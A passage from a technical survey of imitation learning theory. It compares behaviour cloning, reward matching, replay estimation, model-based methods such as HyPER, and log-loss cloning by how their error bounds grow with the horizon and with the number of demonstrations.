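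Their first algorithm, HyPE, trains the learner's Q-function on a mixture of its own experience and the expert's recorded steps. The learner can find good states from the expert's data instead of by chance. With M training iterations per round, the learner's part of the bound is of order T²/√M. Keeping that part linear in T takes about T² iterations, and keeping it constant takes about T⁴. For T = 100, that is 10,000 iterations in the linear case and 100 million in the constant case, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee requires the expert's policy to be one the learner can choose. It also requires strong assumptions about the environment and the class of Q-functions, which must contain the result of every Q-learning update.

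A second algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from the same mixture of data. It can then reset to expert states inside the model, even if the real environment allows no resets. It interacts with the real environment only to check policies and improve the model. The learner's part of the bound is (ε_π + 2√ε_M)T², where ε_π is the error in choosing policies and ε_M is the error in the model. Because of the square root, a model error of 0.0001 contributes as much as a policy error of 0.02.

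| Method | What it requires | Where it saves practice | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward matching | practice from the normal start | nowhere | 2εT |
| MMDP and NRMM | resets to expert states | no search from the start | ε̄T² |
| FILTER | resets to expert states | less search from the start | the smaller of ε̄T² and ε_RL·T |
| HyPE | expert actions and a suitable class of Q-functions | less search, without resets | order T²/√M, plus the discriminator's regret |
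| HyPER | an accurate learned model | most practice moves into the model | (ε_π + 2√ε_M)T², plus the discriminator's regret |

The errors in the last column have different units, so the powers of T alone don't rank the methods.

Ren and colleagues tested HyPE and HyPER on simulated walking robots with random disturbances and 64 demonstrations. Both approached the expert's performance faster than FILTER, standard reward matching and cloning, and their lead grew on the harder tasks. HyPER used only 150,000 real steps, compared with a million for the others.

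A large maze was a harder test of exploration. Standard reward matching and FILTER scored zero. HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning unless it could reset the real environment. HyPER beat cloning without real resets, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the practice that HyPE needed with resets. The expert's actions were clearly useful during practice on this task, since FILTER used only the expert's states and did worse than HyPE.

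Other work from 2024 supports the same idea. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* adds expert steps to the learner's stored experience and uses the expert's next action to estimate the value of expert states. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learner with expert data in its stored experience still needed 0.7 to 1.5 million steps of practice (140 to 299 iterations of 5,000 steps each) to reach 90% of the expert's performance on four walking tasks.

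IQ-Learn, an earlier method, removes the inner search by learning a Q-function and deriving the implied reward from it. But a Q-function depends on how the environment responds, so demonstrations from cars with different tyre friction may give inconsistent results. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, IQ-Learn did worse than cloning on some tasks and trained unstably on others.

### Later work on cheaper search

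*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) extends expert resets to learners that can't fully copy the expert. Its algorithm, GUITAR, can also start from states in other data, such as imperfect runs by the same robot, which helps when the learner can't reach the expert's states on its own. Its bound has a T²ε term for policy-search error. Setting ε = 1/T makes this term linear in T, but the learner again needs more practice to get the better guarantee.

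*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) moves part of the search to when the robot is acting. SAILOR learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan recoveries from the mistakes the robot actually makes. This may take less computation than preparing in advance for every state the robot could reach.

Optimistic exploration is another way to avoid resets. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), the learner keeps every model of the environment that fits its experience reasonably well. Each round, it chooses the pair of policy and model with the highest predicted reward, then runs the policy to test that prediction. If the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the learner needs on the order of σ²d·log|P|/ε² practice episodes, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a loss of at most ε. Here σ² is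 the variance of the total reward, |P| is the number of candidate models, and d measures how much experience it takes to tell them apart.

This bound contains no explicit T, but it doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound for the tree. If the learner can't generalize from one state to others, d can be as large as the number of states and actions. The four-action tree has about 366 billion decision points over 20 steps. The bound is useful when the environment's structure lets the learner generalize, as when a car handles the same way on every stretch of road.

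The paper also proves a lower bound on practice, which shows that practice is unavoidable when demonstrations are scarce. This bound shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows, so it doesn't show the same when they are plentiful. Both bounds are on the number of episodes and exclude the computation needed to choose the best policy and model in each round. Even with a perfect model of the tree, a planner that can check the reward at only one endpoint at a time may have to check all 1.1 trillion endpoints.

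## How many demonstrations does each method need as the horizon grows?

The bounds 2εT, εμT and 2εT² take the matching error ε as given, but a learner has to reach that error with a limited number n of expert trajectories. The simplest case to analyze is the tabular one, where the learner treats each of finitely many states separately. If the expert is deterministic and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the worst-case gap is of order T²/n for cloning and T/√n for plain reward matching. Both also grow with the number of states |S|, which the rates below omit unless it matters.

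### Cloning and the states missing from the data

A deterministic expert has to show its action in a state only once, so a cloned policy errs only in states missing from the demonstrations. Suppose the expert reaches some state at step 5 with probability p. That state is missing from all n demonstrations at that step with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state there. This contribution is at most about 0.37/n for any p, because common states almost always appear in the demonstrations and the expert seldom reaches very rare ones. The error rate ε is therefore of order 1/n, and the bound εT² becomes T²/n.

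Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, prove this bound and show that no algorithm using only recordings can improve on it by more than a constant factor. They show this with a hard problem in which the expert's action leads to a fresh random draw of the next state, usually a common state and occasionally one of several rare ones. Any other action leads to a state with no reward and no way out. The expert's action in a state can also change from step to step, so a recording of step 4 doesn't help at step 5.

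Suppose there are ten rare states, each with probability 1/1,000, and the learner has 999 recordings. At any step, the learner has a 10 × 0.001 × 0.37, or 0.37%, chance of meeting a rare state that none of the recordings show at that step. It then guesses between two actions and is wrong half the time. It loses about 9 points over 100 steps and about 33 over 200.

The older quadratic example by Ross and Bagnell sets no such limit. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning solves it perfectly after one demonstration.

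### Why the expert's averages are noisy

The 2021 analysis of reward matching assumed that the expert's averages could be estimated to any accuracy, but n recordings give only sample averages. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues show in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* that a learner can do worse by matching these sample averages exactly.

In a driving version of their example, a car starts at a junction where the expert always takes the main exit. That exit leads to a fast road or a slow road with equal probability, while a side exit always leads to the slow road. The car can't change roads, and it earns one point per step on the fast road and nothing elsewhere.

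In 100 recordings, the number of cars on the slow road has a standard deviation of 5, so a count of 55 would not be unusual. A learner can reproduce that 55% by taking the side exit 10% of the time. This creates a mismatch at the first step, since the expert never took the side exit, but removes one at each of the 99 later steps. The learner therefore selects this policy and loses 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 points. A policy cloned from a single recording would take the main exit and lose nothing.

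With 10,000 recordings, an equally unlucky sample would be off by half a percentage point, and the loss would be about 0.5. A hundred times as much data reduces the loss only tenfold, as the rate T/√n implies. Swamy and colleagues prove that plain reward matching can't avoid this rate in the worst case, even with two states, two actions and perfect optimization.

### Replaying the expert's actions in a simulator

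The learner at the junction already knows what the expert does there. Its estimate is noisy only because traffic control sent slightly too many of the recorded cars down the slow road. A simulator can repeat that random choice thousands of times, which is the idea behind replay estimation:

1. Split the recordings into two halves and clone a policy from the first.
2. Run the cloned policy in the simulator many times, and count each run for as long as it stays in states where the first half shows the expert's action.
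3. Use the second half to estimate the expert's behaviour on trajectories that have left those states.
4. Add the two estimates and give the sum to an ordinary reward-matching method.

The split is necessary because every state in the first half is familiar by definition, so that half can't be used to estimate how often the expert visits unfamiliar states.

A rough calculation gives the resulting rate. With unlimited simulation, the only noise left comes from trajectories that leave the familiar states. The chance of leaving them is of order 1/n per step, so the fraction q that does so at some point is of order T/n. An estimate of q from about n recordings has a standard deviation of about √(q/n), and each of these trajectories can carry up to T points. The error is then of order

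T · √(q/n) = T · √(T/n²) = T^1.5/n.

If n is smaller than T, this estimate of q exceeds 1. Setting q to 1 gives a rate of T/√n, the same as plain reward matching. The guarantee for replay estimation is the smaller of the two rates, up to logarithmic factors.

Continuous states rarely repeat exactly, so Swamy and colleagues clone several policies and treat a state as familiar if the policies agree on the action. They tested the method on simulated walking and hopping robots, with about 1,000 steps per episode and at most 20 demonstrations. With 12 demonstrations on the walker, replay estimation nearly matched the expert, while plain reward matching made little progress. The simulator was almost deterministic, so they suggest that randomness in the starting position was enough for replay to help. After publication they tuned the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own code, which narrowed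 replay estimation's lead on the versions with added noise but did not remove it.

### Where the rates cross

For T = 100, with constants and the number of states left out, the rates are as follows.

| Demonstrations n | Cloning, T²/n | Plain reward matching, T/√n | Replay estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.05 |

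Cloning starts to have a lower error than plain reward matching at n = T², or 10,000 demonstrations when T = 100. A method whose loss is linear in the horizon can do worse than one whose loss is quadratic if the linear method's error shrinks more slowly with data, as it does here. Including the number of states, |S|, moves the crossover to |S|T². For 20 states, that is 200,000 demonstrations at T = 100, far more than most robotics projects collect, and 20 million at T = 1,000.

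The cloning and reward-matching columns describe different worst cases. Cloning loses nothing at the junction, and reward matching can do well on problems where cloning fails. But training both and keeping the better policy doesn't achieve replay estimation's rate. If a coin flip decides which of the two hard problems the learner faces, each policy does badly on one of them.

### How much knowing the dynamics can help

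Replay estimation extends Mimic-MD, a tabular algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues introduced in 2020 for a learner that knows exactly how the environment responds. Their lower bound for that setting was only T/n, which left open whether a better algorithm could achieve a loss linear in T while keeping the fast 1/n rate.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that with three or more states, every algorithm loses on the order of T^1.5/n on some problem. With two states, the best rate is T/n, up to logarithmic factors. They attribute the improvement over T²/n to the learner's ability to plan a return to familiar states, which requires knowing where its actions lead.

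These results hold even if the expert is bad at the task. If the expert is known to be optimal for the true reward, the learner can rule out every candidate reward under which some other policy would do better. This lowers the loss from T^1.5/n to T/n on the four-state problem that Rajaraman and colleagues use for their lower bound. In problems with three states and a reward only at the last step, the loss falls to order 1/n and no longer depends on T. Without assuming an optimal expert, no algorithm can reliably do better than √T/n on these three-state problems, which is ten times larger than 1/n when T = 100. The assumption doesn't improve the worst case for a learner that has only recordings.

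All these counts treat the simulator as free and leave out the cost of practice.

### Queries, recoverability and policies that change at every step

In the worst case, an interactive expert is no more useful than recordings. Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2020 that the T²/n lower bound also holds for a learner that can query the expert throughout n episodes. The n episodes are too few to visit all the rare states at every step, and even the expert can't escape from the bad state.

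The comparison changes when the expert can recover. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021), Rajaraman, Han and colleagues constructed a DAgger-style learner whose error rate on its own states is of order 1/n. The bound εμT then becomes μT/n, and they prove that no learner with queries can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. A learner with only recordings can still lose T²/n, even when μ is 1. For μ = 1, T = 100 and n = 1,000, the two rates are 0.1 and 10 points.

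The proof adds a single recovery action to the bad state and hides it among at least T actions. As in LOOP, the recordings don't show the expert's action there. With 100 actions, a learner that tries a different one at each step needs about half the episode, or 50 tries on average, to find the recovery action, while a single query identifies it.

This gap depends on allowing a different policy at every step, so that each trajectory provides only one example for each of the T policies. If every step uses the same parameters, a trajectory provides T examples for a single policy. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, for an expert that chooses actions by a linear rule with d parameters, cloning loses on the order of dT/n when the steps share parameters and dT²/n when they don't.

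The proof counts whole trajectories instead of steps. If the cloned policy makes at least one mistake on a fraction γ of the expert's trajectories, it loses at most γT, and γ falls to order d/n with n demonstrations. For a fixed d, cloning with shared parameters therefore has the same T/n rate as a learner that can query an expert with μ = 1.

### When one demonstration is enough

The rate T/√n also seems to conflict with practical results. On simulated robots, adversarial methods such as GAIL often match the expert after one demonstration of 1,000 steps, even though the tabular bound guarantees nothing in that case. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, attribute this to the tasks themselves, in which a walking robot that takes a wrong action usually falls and earns no further reward.

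TV-AIL is a reward-matching method that minimizes the total absolute difference between the learner's and the expert's frequencies of state-action pairs at each step. The table gives the average reward that TV-AIL and cloning each lost relative to the expert on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a single demonstration.

| Horizon | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2.6 | 571 | 2,543 | 6,241 |
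| TV-AIL | 16 | −6 | 33 | −32 |

A small example shows how the method can choose correctly in a state it has never seen. There are two good states and a bad one that the learner can't leave. Each episode lasts two steps and starts in either good state with equal probability. The expert's action leads to a random good state, and the wrong action leads to the bad one. Suppose both of the learner's recordings start in the first good state. Cloning has to guess when an episode starts in the second good state, so it takes the wrong action at step 1 with probability ½ × ½ = 0.25 and loses 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points on average.

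TV-AIL also has no record of the second state at step 1, and its mismatch at that step is the same whichever action it takes there. But the wrong action leads to the bad state at step 2, which the expert never visits. If TV-AIL takes the expert's action with probability β, its total mismatch is 2 − β, which is smallest when β = 1, so it copies the expert exactly.

Xu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens over any horizon if every wrong action leads to a permanent bad state and the expert's action can lead to any good one. The learner recovers the expert's action at every step except possibly the last, which has no later step to guide it. The gap is at most of order 1 point and shrinks with more data as √(|S|/n). In a 20-state problem of this kind with 1,000 steps and one demonstration, cloning lost 998.9 points and TV-AIL lost 0.71. The estimates of the expert's frequencies still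 had a large total error of 1,895, but it did little harm because the learner could not reproduce it by deviating from the expert.

The opposite case is a problem in which actions have no effect on the state. Suppose each episode stays in one of two states, chosen with equal probability, and only the expert's action earns a point. Of ten recordings, four are in the first state and six in the second. A learner that always copies the expert is in each state half the time, so its total mismatch with the recordings is 0.2 at each step. A policy that takes the wrong action 20% of the time in the first state also has a mismatch of 0.2, so matching alone can't rule it out. That policy loses 0.1 points per step, or 10 over 100 steps, while cloning loses nothing. Xu and colleagues find that the rate T/√n is tight for TV-AIL on such problems.

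The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on whether a wrong action has visible consequences later. When a robot falls over, the discriminator gets hundreds of steps of evidence, but it gets only one when a mistake lowers the reward without changing the state.

### Policy classes and reward classes

Most real problems have too many states to treat separately, so the learner has to choose from a class of policies or rewards. The number of demonstrations needed then depends on the size of that class instead of the number of states.

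Cloning has to identify the expert's policy from a class Π. Suppose the expert is deterministic and another policy departs from it somewhere on a fraction γ of the expert's trajectories. That policy agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − γ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−γn). About log|Π|/γ demonstrations are therefore enough to eliminate every policy in the class that departs from the expert at least this often. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, any remaining policy loses at most γ relative to the expert, so on the order of log|Π|/α demonstrations are enough to limit the loss to α.

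Reward matching uses demonstrations only to estimate the expert's expected total reward under each candidate reward function in a class R. It finds a policy by interacting with the environment, so it doesn't have to identify the expert's policy from the demonstrations. For any one reward function, the average over n demonstrations misses the true value by more than α with probability at most 2e^(−2nα²). Estimating the value under every reward function in R to within α therefore takes on the order of log|R|/α² demonstrations. If R contains only one reward function, the learner needs no demonstrations, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning.

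The model-based method of Li and colleagues, which explores optimistically with a set of plausible models, has a sharper bound. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of

σ_E² · log|R|/α² + log|R|/α

demonstrations, where σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any candidate. The variance matters because an average of n similar numbers is more accurate than an average of n widely scattered ones. With 1,000 candidate rewards and α = 0.01, the formula gives about 18,000 demonstrations for the largest possible variance, 0.25, and about 690 for a variance of zero.

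The horizon appears in neither count, provided that the classes don't grow with it. This is partly because loss is measured on a 0-to-1 scale. If the total reward can reach T, a loss of α on that scale is a loss of αT points, and the variance term again gives a gap of order T/√n. For cloning, the gap is of order T·log|Π|/n. If each step has a separate policy, log|Π| is proportional to T, so the gap is again of order T²/n. If the steps share parameters, log|Π| doesn't depend on the horizon, as Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) also note in *Learning When to Stop*.

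Which method needs fewer demonstrations depends on how large the policy and reward classes are and on how random the environment is. For α = 0.01, cloning needs about 10,000 demonstrations if log|Π| is 100, and about 10 million if it is 100,000, as it might be for a large network. Reward matching with the 1,000 candidate rewards above needs at most about 18,000. But with a deterministic expert, random dynamics raise only the reward-matching count, because cloning has to learn only what the expert did, not where it ended up. If the expert acts at random, cloning's count also grows as 1/α².

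Li and colleagues prove that some problems require on the order of σ_E²/α² demonstrations from any method, even one that can practise, so their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log|R|. They also tested their method on three simulated robots with 64 demonstrations each. On the humanoid it scored 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the expert, 1,614 for GAIL and 343 for cloning. On the other two robots it was about level with the best earlier method. GAIL had matched the expert on a humanoid in Ho and Ermon's tests, so its low score here may come from the amount of practice or the tuning. The comparison doesn't test the bound, because the number of demonstrations was fixed.

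### Fast rates for inverse reinforcement learning

Some measures of imitation error can fall faster than the 1/√n rate for the expert's averages. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies the reward game with a bonus for randomness, where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories, and proves that this divergence falls as 1/n, down to the level of the best policy that any reward in the class can produce. Earlier analyses of inverse reinforcement learning had given rates of 1/√n.

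The improvement comes from the shape of the training loss. Noise in the recordings still shifts the estimated weights by an amount of order 1/√n. But the bonus for randomness makes the loss curve upward around its minimum, so a small shift increases the loss only in proportion to the square of the shift. With 10,000 demonstrations, a shift of order 0.01 in the weights produces a divergence of order 0.0001.

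The result requires that different weights lead to different behaviour and that n exceed a threshold. This threshold rises as the bonus for randomness shrinks, and in the general version of the bound it can also grow with the horizon. When the dynamics are deterministic and the class contains the expert's reward, the rate is of order d/n, which matches a lower bound on the error in the weights up to logarithmic factors.

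A fast rate for the divergence doesn't guarantee a fast rate for lost reward. When the expert's policy is stochastic, the difference in expected reward can be as large as the square root of the divergence, which is again of order 1/√n. The result is therefore consistent with the lower bound of σ_E²/α² demonstrations.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, in a deterministic environment, this form of inverse reinforcement learning gives the same answer as maximum-likelihood cloning restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the class (with the bonus included). Given the same recordings, the two methods then differ only in the class they search. Cloning with a suitable d-parameter policy class also achieves d/n. Inverse reinforcement learning is preferable when a few features describe the expert's goal but the expert's policy is hard to write down, and cloning is preferable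 when the policy is simple but no reward in the class explains it.

With random dynamics, the two methods give different answers because the likelihood corrects for lucky and unlucky transitions in the demonstrations and the reward game does not. That correction may reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but it makes the optimization problem non-convex. It is an open question whether any algorithm can use the data optimally and still run efficiently, even with finitely many states.

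## Must cloning from a fixed dataset lose quadratically in the horizon?

Behaviour cloning needs only recordings and ordinary supervised learning, so it is the least demanding method in this family. Its known weakness is that its error bound, εT², grows quadratically with the horizon T. Whether a cloned policy loses that much depends on where in an episode its mistakes occur, which can't be determined from the error rate ε alone.

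### From the first mistake to εT²

The classical argument goes back to Ross and Bagnell in 2010. A simple version considers the steps up to the learner's first mistake. Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let eₜ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the state the expert reaches at step t. The cloning error ε is the average of e₁, …, e_T.

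Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so the first mistake comes at step t with probability at most eₜ. After that the learner may earn nothing, which costs at most T − t + 1 points. Adding up the steps gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Σₜ eₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ eₜ = εT².

If eₜ is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the first sum is 5.05 points, close to the 4.79 that the swerving car loses.

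The bound for a cloned policy in the off-policy Q game was nearly the same, 2εT². The factor of 2 appears because rewards in that game range from −1 to 1. Both bounds come from assuming that the learner does as badly as possible after it leaves the expert's path.

### When the recordings cover the learner's states

The worst case is too pessimistic if the expert sometimes visits the states that the learner's mistakes lead to. Spencer and colleagues measure this with a constant C: at every step, the learner is at most C times as likely as the expert to be in any given state. A policy that errs at rate ε on the expert's states then errs at rate at most Cε on its own. Putting that rate into the DAgger bound gives

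J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ min(CμεT, εT²).

Suppose wind sometimes pushes the expert's car onto the shoulder, and the car can return to the road in one step. The expert spends 1% of its time on the shoulder, and the learner spends 5%. Then C is 5 and μ is 1. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.5 points instead of 10.

Coverage helps only if Cμ is smaller than T. On CLIFF, μ equals T, so recordings of the expert at the bottom would not improve the bound. On LOOP, the expert never visits s₂, so C is infinite for any learner that visits it. C also depends on the trained policy, so nobody can compute it from the recordings before training.

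A low average error can hide poor coverage. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that receives its previous action as input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so repeating the last action predicts the recordings very well. But once the car brakes by mistake, it keeps braking, in a situation that rarely appears in the recordings.

If a simulator is available, the learner can correct for the difference in states. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, estimates how often the learner visits each recorded state relative to the expert, and weights the cloning loss by that ratio. The bound becomes μT(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. The ratios depend on the policy being trained, so ALICE either trains one step of the episode at a time or alternates between simulation and retraining, as DAgger does. ALICE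 needs no further answers from the expert.

Spencer and colleagues could not show a gain from ALICE on standard benchmarks because plain cloning left almost no room for improvement. With 25 expert trajectories, cloning scored 500 out of 500 on CartPole, 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on Walker2d, and 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper. The largest shortfall was on Ant, where cloning scored 3,353 against 4,186, with a standard deviation of 1,801. Adding the previous action to the input lowered the Walker2d score to 4,451 and the Ant score to 2,919, but scores varied too much for these drops to mean much.

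Their explanation is that the learner's network can represent the expert on these tasks, so ε is close to zero and there is little error to compound. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning did badly, including some by Ho and Ermon, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks. Their published scores don't include the humanoid, where Ho and Ermon found the widest gap.

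### AdVIL against cloning and ValueDICE

AdVIL plays the off-policy Q game directly on the recordings. In each iteration, the discriminator f takes a gradient step that raises the payoff U₂, and the policy takes a step that lowers it. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the discriminator's learning rate was 100 times the policy's, so f stayed close to the best response.

Whether AdVIL differs from cloning depends on which functions the discriminator may use. Suppose the expert is deterministic and f can be any function between −½ and ½. The discriminator's best choice is then −½ for the expert's action and ½ for every other action, and the payoff is the learner's error rate. With a smaller class, AdVIL can put more weight on mistakes that plausible Q-functions penalize heavily. In driving, for example, it might prioritize avoiding the ditch over matching the expert's position within the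 lane. But the designer has to choose the class using outside knowledge of the task, since the recordings don't show which mistakes are serious.

Swamy and colleagues trained AdVIL, ValueDICE and cloning on 5 to 25 trajectories from HalfCheetah and Ant, with five runs each. AdVIL converged in 50,000 steps on HalfCheetah and 100,000 on Ant, while ValueDICE trained for 500,000 on both. They had to change ValueDICE's public code to make the comparison fair, because the code used new learner trajectories to compute a regularization term even when that term was switched off.

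AdVIL's final policies were about as good as those of the other two methods on most tasks, but training them required small learning rates, large batches and regularization of both players. Performance could also collapse if training went on too long. The collapse appears as sudden swings in the policy's loss, so a user can stop training in time without running the policy. Cloning gets similar results with less trouble, at least on tasks where it already comes close to the expert. The experiments don't show whether AdVIL would do better on harder tasks.

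### Log-loss cloning

The classical analysis treats ε as given. Foster and colleagues first combine it with a standard result from supervised learning to find out how many demonstrations cloning needs. If the policy class Π contains the expert, n trajectories bring ε down to order log|Π|/n. When the total reward lies between 0 and R, the gap is at most of order RTε, and therefore at most of order RT·log|Π|/n. With dense rewards R equals T, so the bound is quadratic in T.

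They then show that the factor T is unnecessary. Their algorithm is ordinary cloning with a logarithmic loss, which chooses the policy in Π that minimizes

Σᵢ Σₜ log( 1 / π(aₜ | sₜ) ),

where i runs over the n expert trajectories and t over the steps of each. Because logarithms add, the inner sum is −log of the probability that the learner would take all of the expert's actions on that trajectory. A learner that gives each of those actions a probability of 0.99 has a 37% chance of matching all of them over 100 steps, and a 13% chance over 200.

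The environment's transition probabilities multiply this figure by the same factor for every policy, so minimizing the loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded trajectories most likely.

Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories:

D² = Σₒ ( √P_π(o) − √P_E(o) )²,

where P_π(o) and P_E(o) are the probabilities that the learner and the expert produce trajectory o. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they never produce the same trajectory.

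A short calculation shows how fast D² falls with data. For a policy π at squared distance D², the average of √(P_π(o)/P_E(o)) over the expert's trajectories is 1 − D²/2. For n independent trajectories, the product of these ratios has average (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). Cloning can prefer π to the expert's own policy only if the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is no larger than the product's average. Adding up over the |Π| policies in the class, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ the cloned policy satisfies

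D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon appears nowhere in this bound, because n counts trajectories and a long trajectory still counts as one.

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the imitation gap is at most 4R·D². With high probability, the gap is therefore at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Suppose a task is scored between 0 and 1, log|Π| = 100, and there are 10,000 demonstrations. With 95% probability, the cloned policy loses at most 0.083 relative to the expert, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

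### One disagreement anywhere on the trajectory

The step from D² to lost reward goes through the probability ρ of any disagreement on a whole trajectory. Take a trajectory from the expert and ask the learner for an action in each of its states. ρ is the probability that at least one answer differs from what the expert did. Write Z(o) for the product of the learner's probabilities for the expert's actions on trajectory o, so that

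ρ = 1 − 𝔼_expert[Z].

The learner itself produces trajectory o with probability P_E(o)·Z(o). Rewards are never negative in total, so the learner's expected reward is at least what it earns on the trajectories it shares with the expert, which is the expert's average of Z times the total reward. Subtracting this from the expert's expected reward gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 𝔼_expert[ (1 − Z) · total reward ] ≤ Rρ.

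The last step is to compare ρ with the Hellinger distance D. For a deterministic expert, D² = 2 − 2·𝔼_expert[√Z]. Since √Z is at most (1 + Z)/2, D² is at least 1 − 𝔼_expert[Z], which is ρ. The gap is therefore at most R·D². The published proof uses another distance as an intermediate step and gets D² ≥ ρ/4, so its bound has an extra factor of 4.

Foster and colleagues consider the symmetry of ρ the critical point. Summing P_E(o)·Z(o) over the expert's trajectories also gives the probability that the learner, acting alone, agrees with the expert from start to finish. So ρ is the same on the learner's trajectories as on the expert's. Per-step error rates don't have this property. The LOOP learner that never leaves s₂ has an error rate of 0.0001 on the expert's states and 0.01 on its own, but its ρ is 0.01 on both.

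The concern in the classical argument is that a policy with few errors on the recordings may make many more when it acts alone. Counting whole trajectories avoids this problem, because a trajectory with fifty mistakes counts the same as a trajectory with one. But every faulty trajectory then counts as a total loss of R, so the bound doesn't account for any ability to recover. For the swerving car over 100 steps, ρ is 0.095 and Rρ is 9.5 points, about twice the actual loss.

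### Where the extra factor of T went

The new bound doesn't contradict εT². The probability of at least one disagreement is at most the expected number of disagreements, which is Tε. So

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Rρ ≤ RTε,

and with R = T the right-hand side is εT². For the loss to grow quadratically at a fixed ε, ρ has to be close to Tε, which happens when most faulty trajectories contain only one mistake.

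The table compares three learners in a task worth up to one point per step. Each cell gives the value for T = 100, then for T = 200.

| How the learner errs | Error rate ε | Any disagreement, ρ | Bound Rρ | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 0.001 at every step | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.095, 0.181 | 9.5, 36 | 10, 40 |
| At every step, in one episode out of 1,000 | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.1, 0.2 | 10, 40 |
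| Once, in one episode out of 100 | 0.0001, 0.00005 | 0.01, 0.01 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Training with log loss bounds ρ directly. If the size of the policy class doesn't depend on the horizon, the same number of demonstrations gives the same bound on ρ however long the episodes are. If the learner's mistakes are isolated, its error rate ε must then fall as 1/T, as in the last row, so εT² grows only linearly.

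Each of the two steps in the classical analysis is tight, but for different learners. The error rate can stay as high as log|Π|/n regardless of the horizon only if mistakes cluster in a rare kind of episode, as in the middle row, while a loss of εT² requires isolated mistakes. No single cloned policy in this setting can therefore lose as much as the product of the two worst cases.

The CLIFF lower bound for off-policy Q matching still holds. It describes a policy whose ε stays fixed while T grows, so ρ = εT grows too. More demonstrations can rule out such a policy, but training that stops at a fixed error per step may still produce it.

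Minimizing the number of mistakes instead of the logarithmic loss also gives a gap of order R·log|Π|/n if every policy in the class is deterministic and training reaches zero errors on the recordings. Foster and colleagues argue that the logarithmic loss is more robust when training is imperfect. If the mistake count stays ε_opt above its minimum, the gap can be as large as RTε_opt, whereas an excess of ε_opt in the logarithmic loss adds only order Rε_opt.

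However, these two tolerances have different units. The mistake count is an average per step, whereas the logarithmic loss is a sum over the trajectory. An excess logarithmic loss of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 100 steps, which brings back the factor T. The clearer advantages of the logarithmic loss are that it works for experts who randomize their actions and that neural networks can be trained to minimize it by gradient descent.

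### Shared parameters

The answer now depends on whether log|Π| grows with the horizon. Suppose there are 20 states and four actions. There are 4²⁰ policies that use the same rule at every step, so log|Π| is about 28. If each of 100 steps has its own rule, log|Π| is about 2,800. With dense rewards (R = 100) and 10,000 demonstrations, R·log|Π|/n is 0.28 points for a shared rule and 28 points for separate rules.

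| | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward within a fixed range R | R·log∣Π∣/n | TR·log∣Π₁∣/n |
| Total reward up to T | T·log∣Π∣/n | T²·log∣Π₁∣/n |

Here Π₁ is the class of rules available at a single step. The quadratic entry is the tabular rate T²/n. No method can improve on this rate from recordings alone, so in the tabular setting cloning must lose quadratically in the horizon.

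The rule may vary from step to step as long as the parameters stay the same. A transformer that writes text, for example, behaves differently at each position but uses the same weights throughout. For policies that apply a softmax to d weighted features, Foster and colleagues show that D² is at most of order d/n times a logarithmic factor that includes T. More flexible infinite classes can bring back a power of T, because small differences in action probabilities add up over an episode and the analysis needs to resolve them more finely. Foster and colleagues leave open the best rate for such classes.

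### What an interactive expert can't improve

Foster and colleagues also show that, with shared parameters, no algorithm can improve on the rate T/n, even if it can query the expert. Their example has a common state and a rare state, and each episode stays in the state where it starts. The probability of starting in the rare state is of order 1/n. The two candidate experts act alike in the common state but choose opposite actions in the rare one, where the correct action earns a point at each step.

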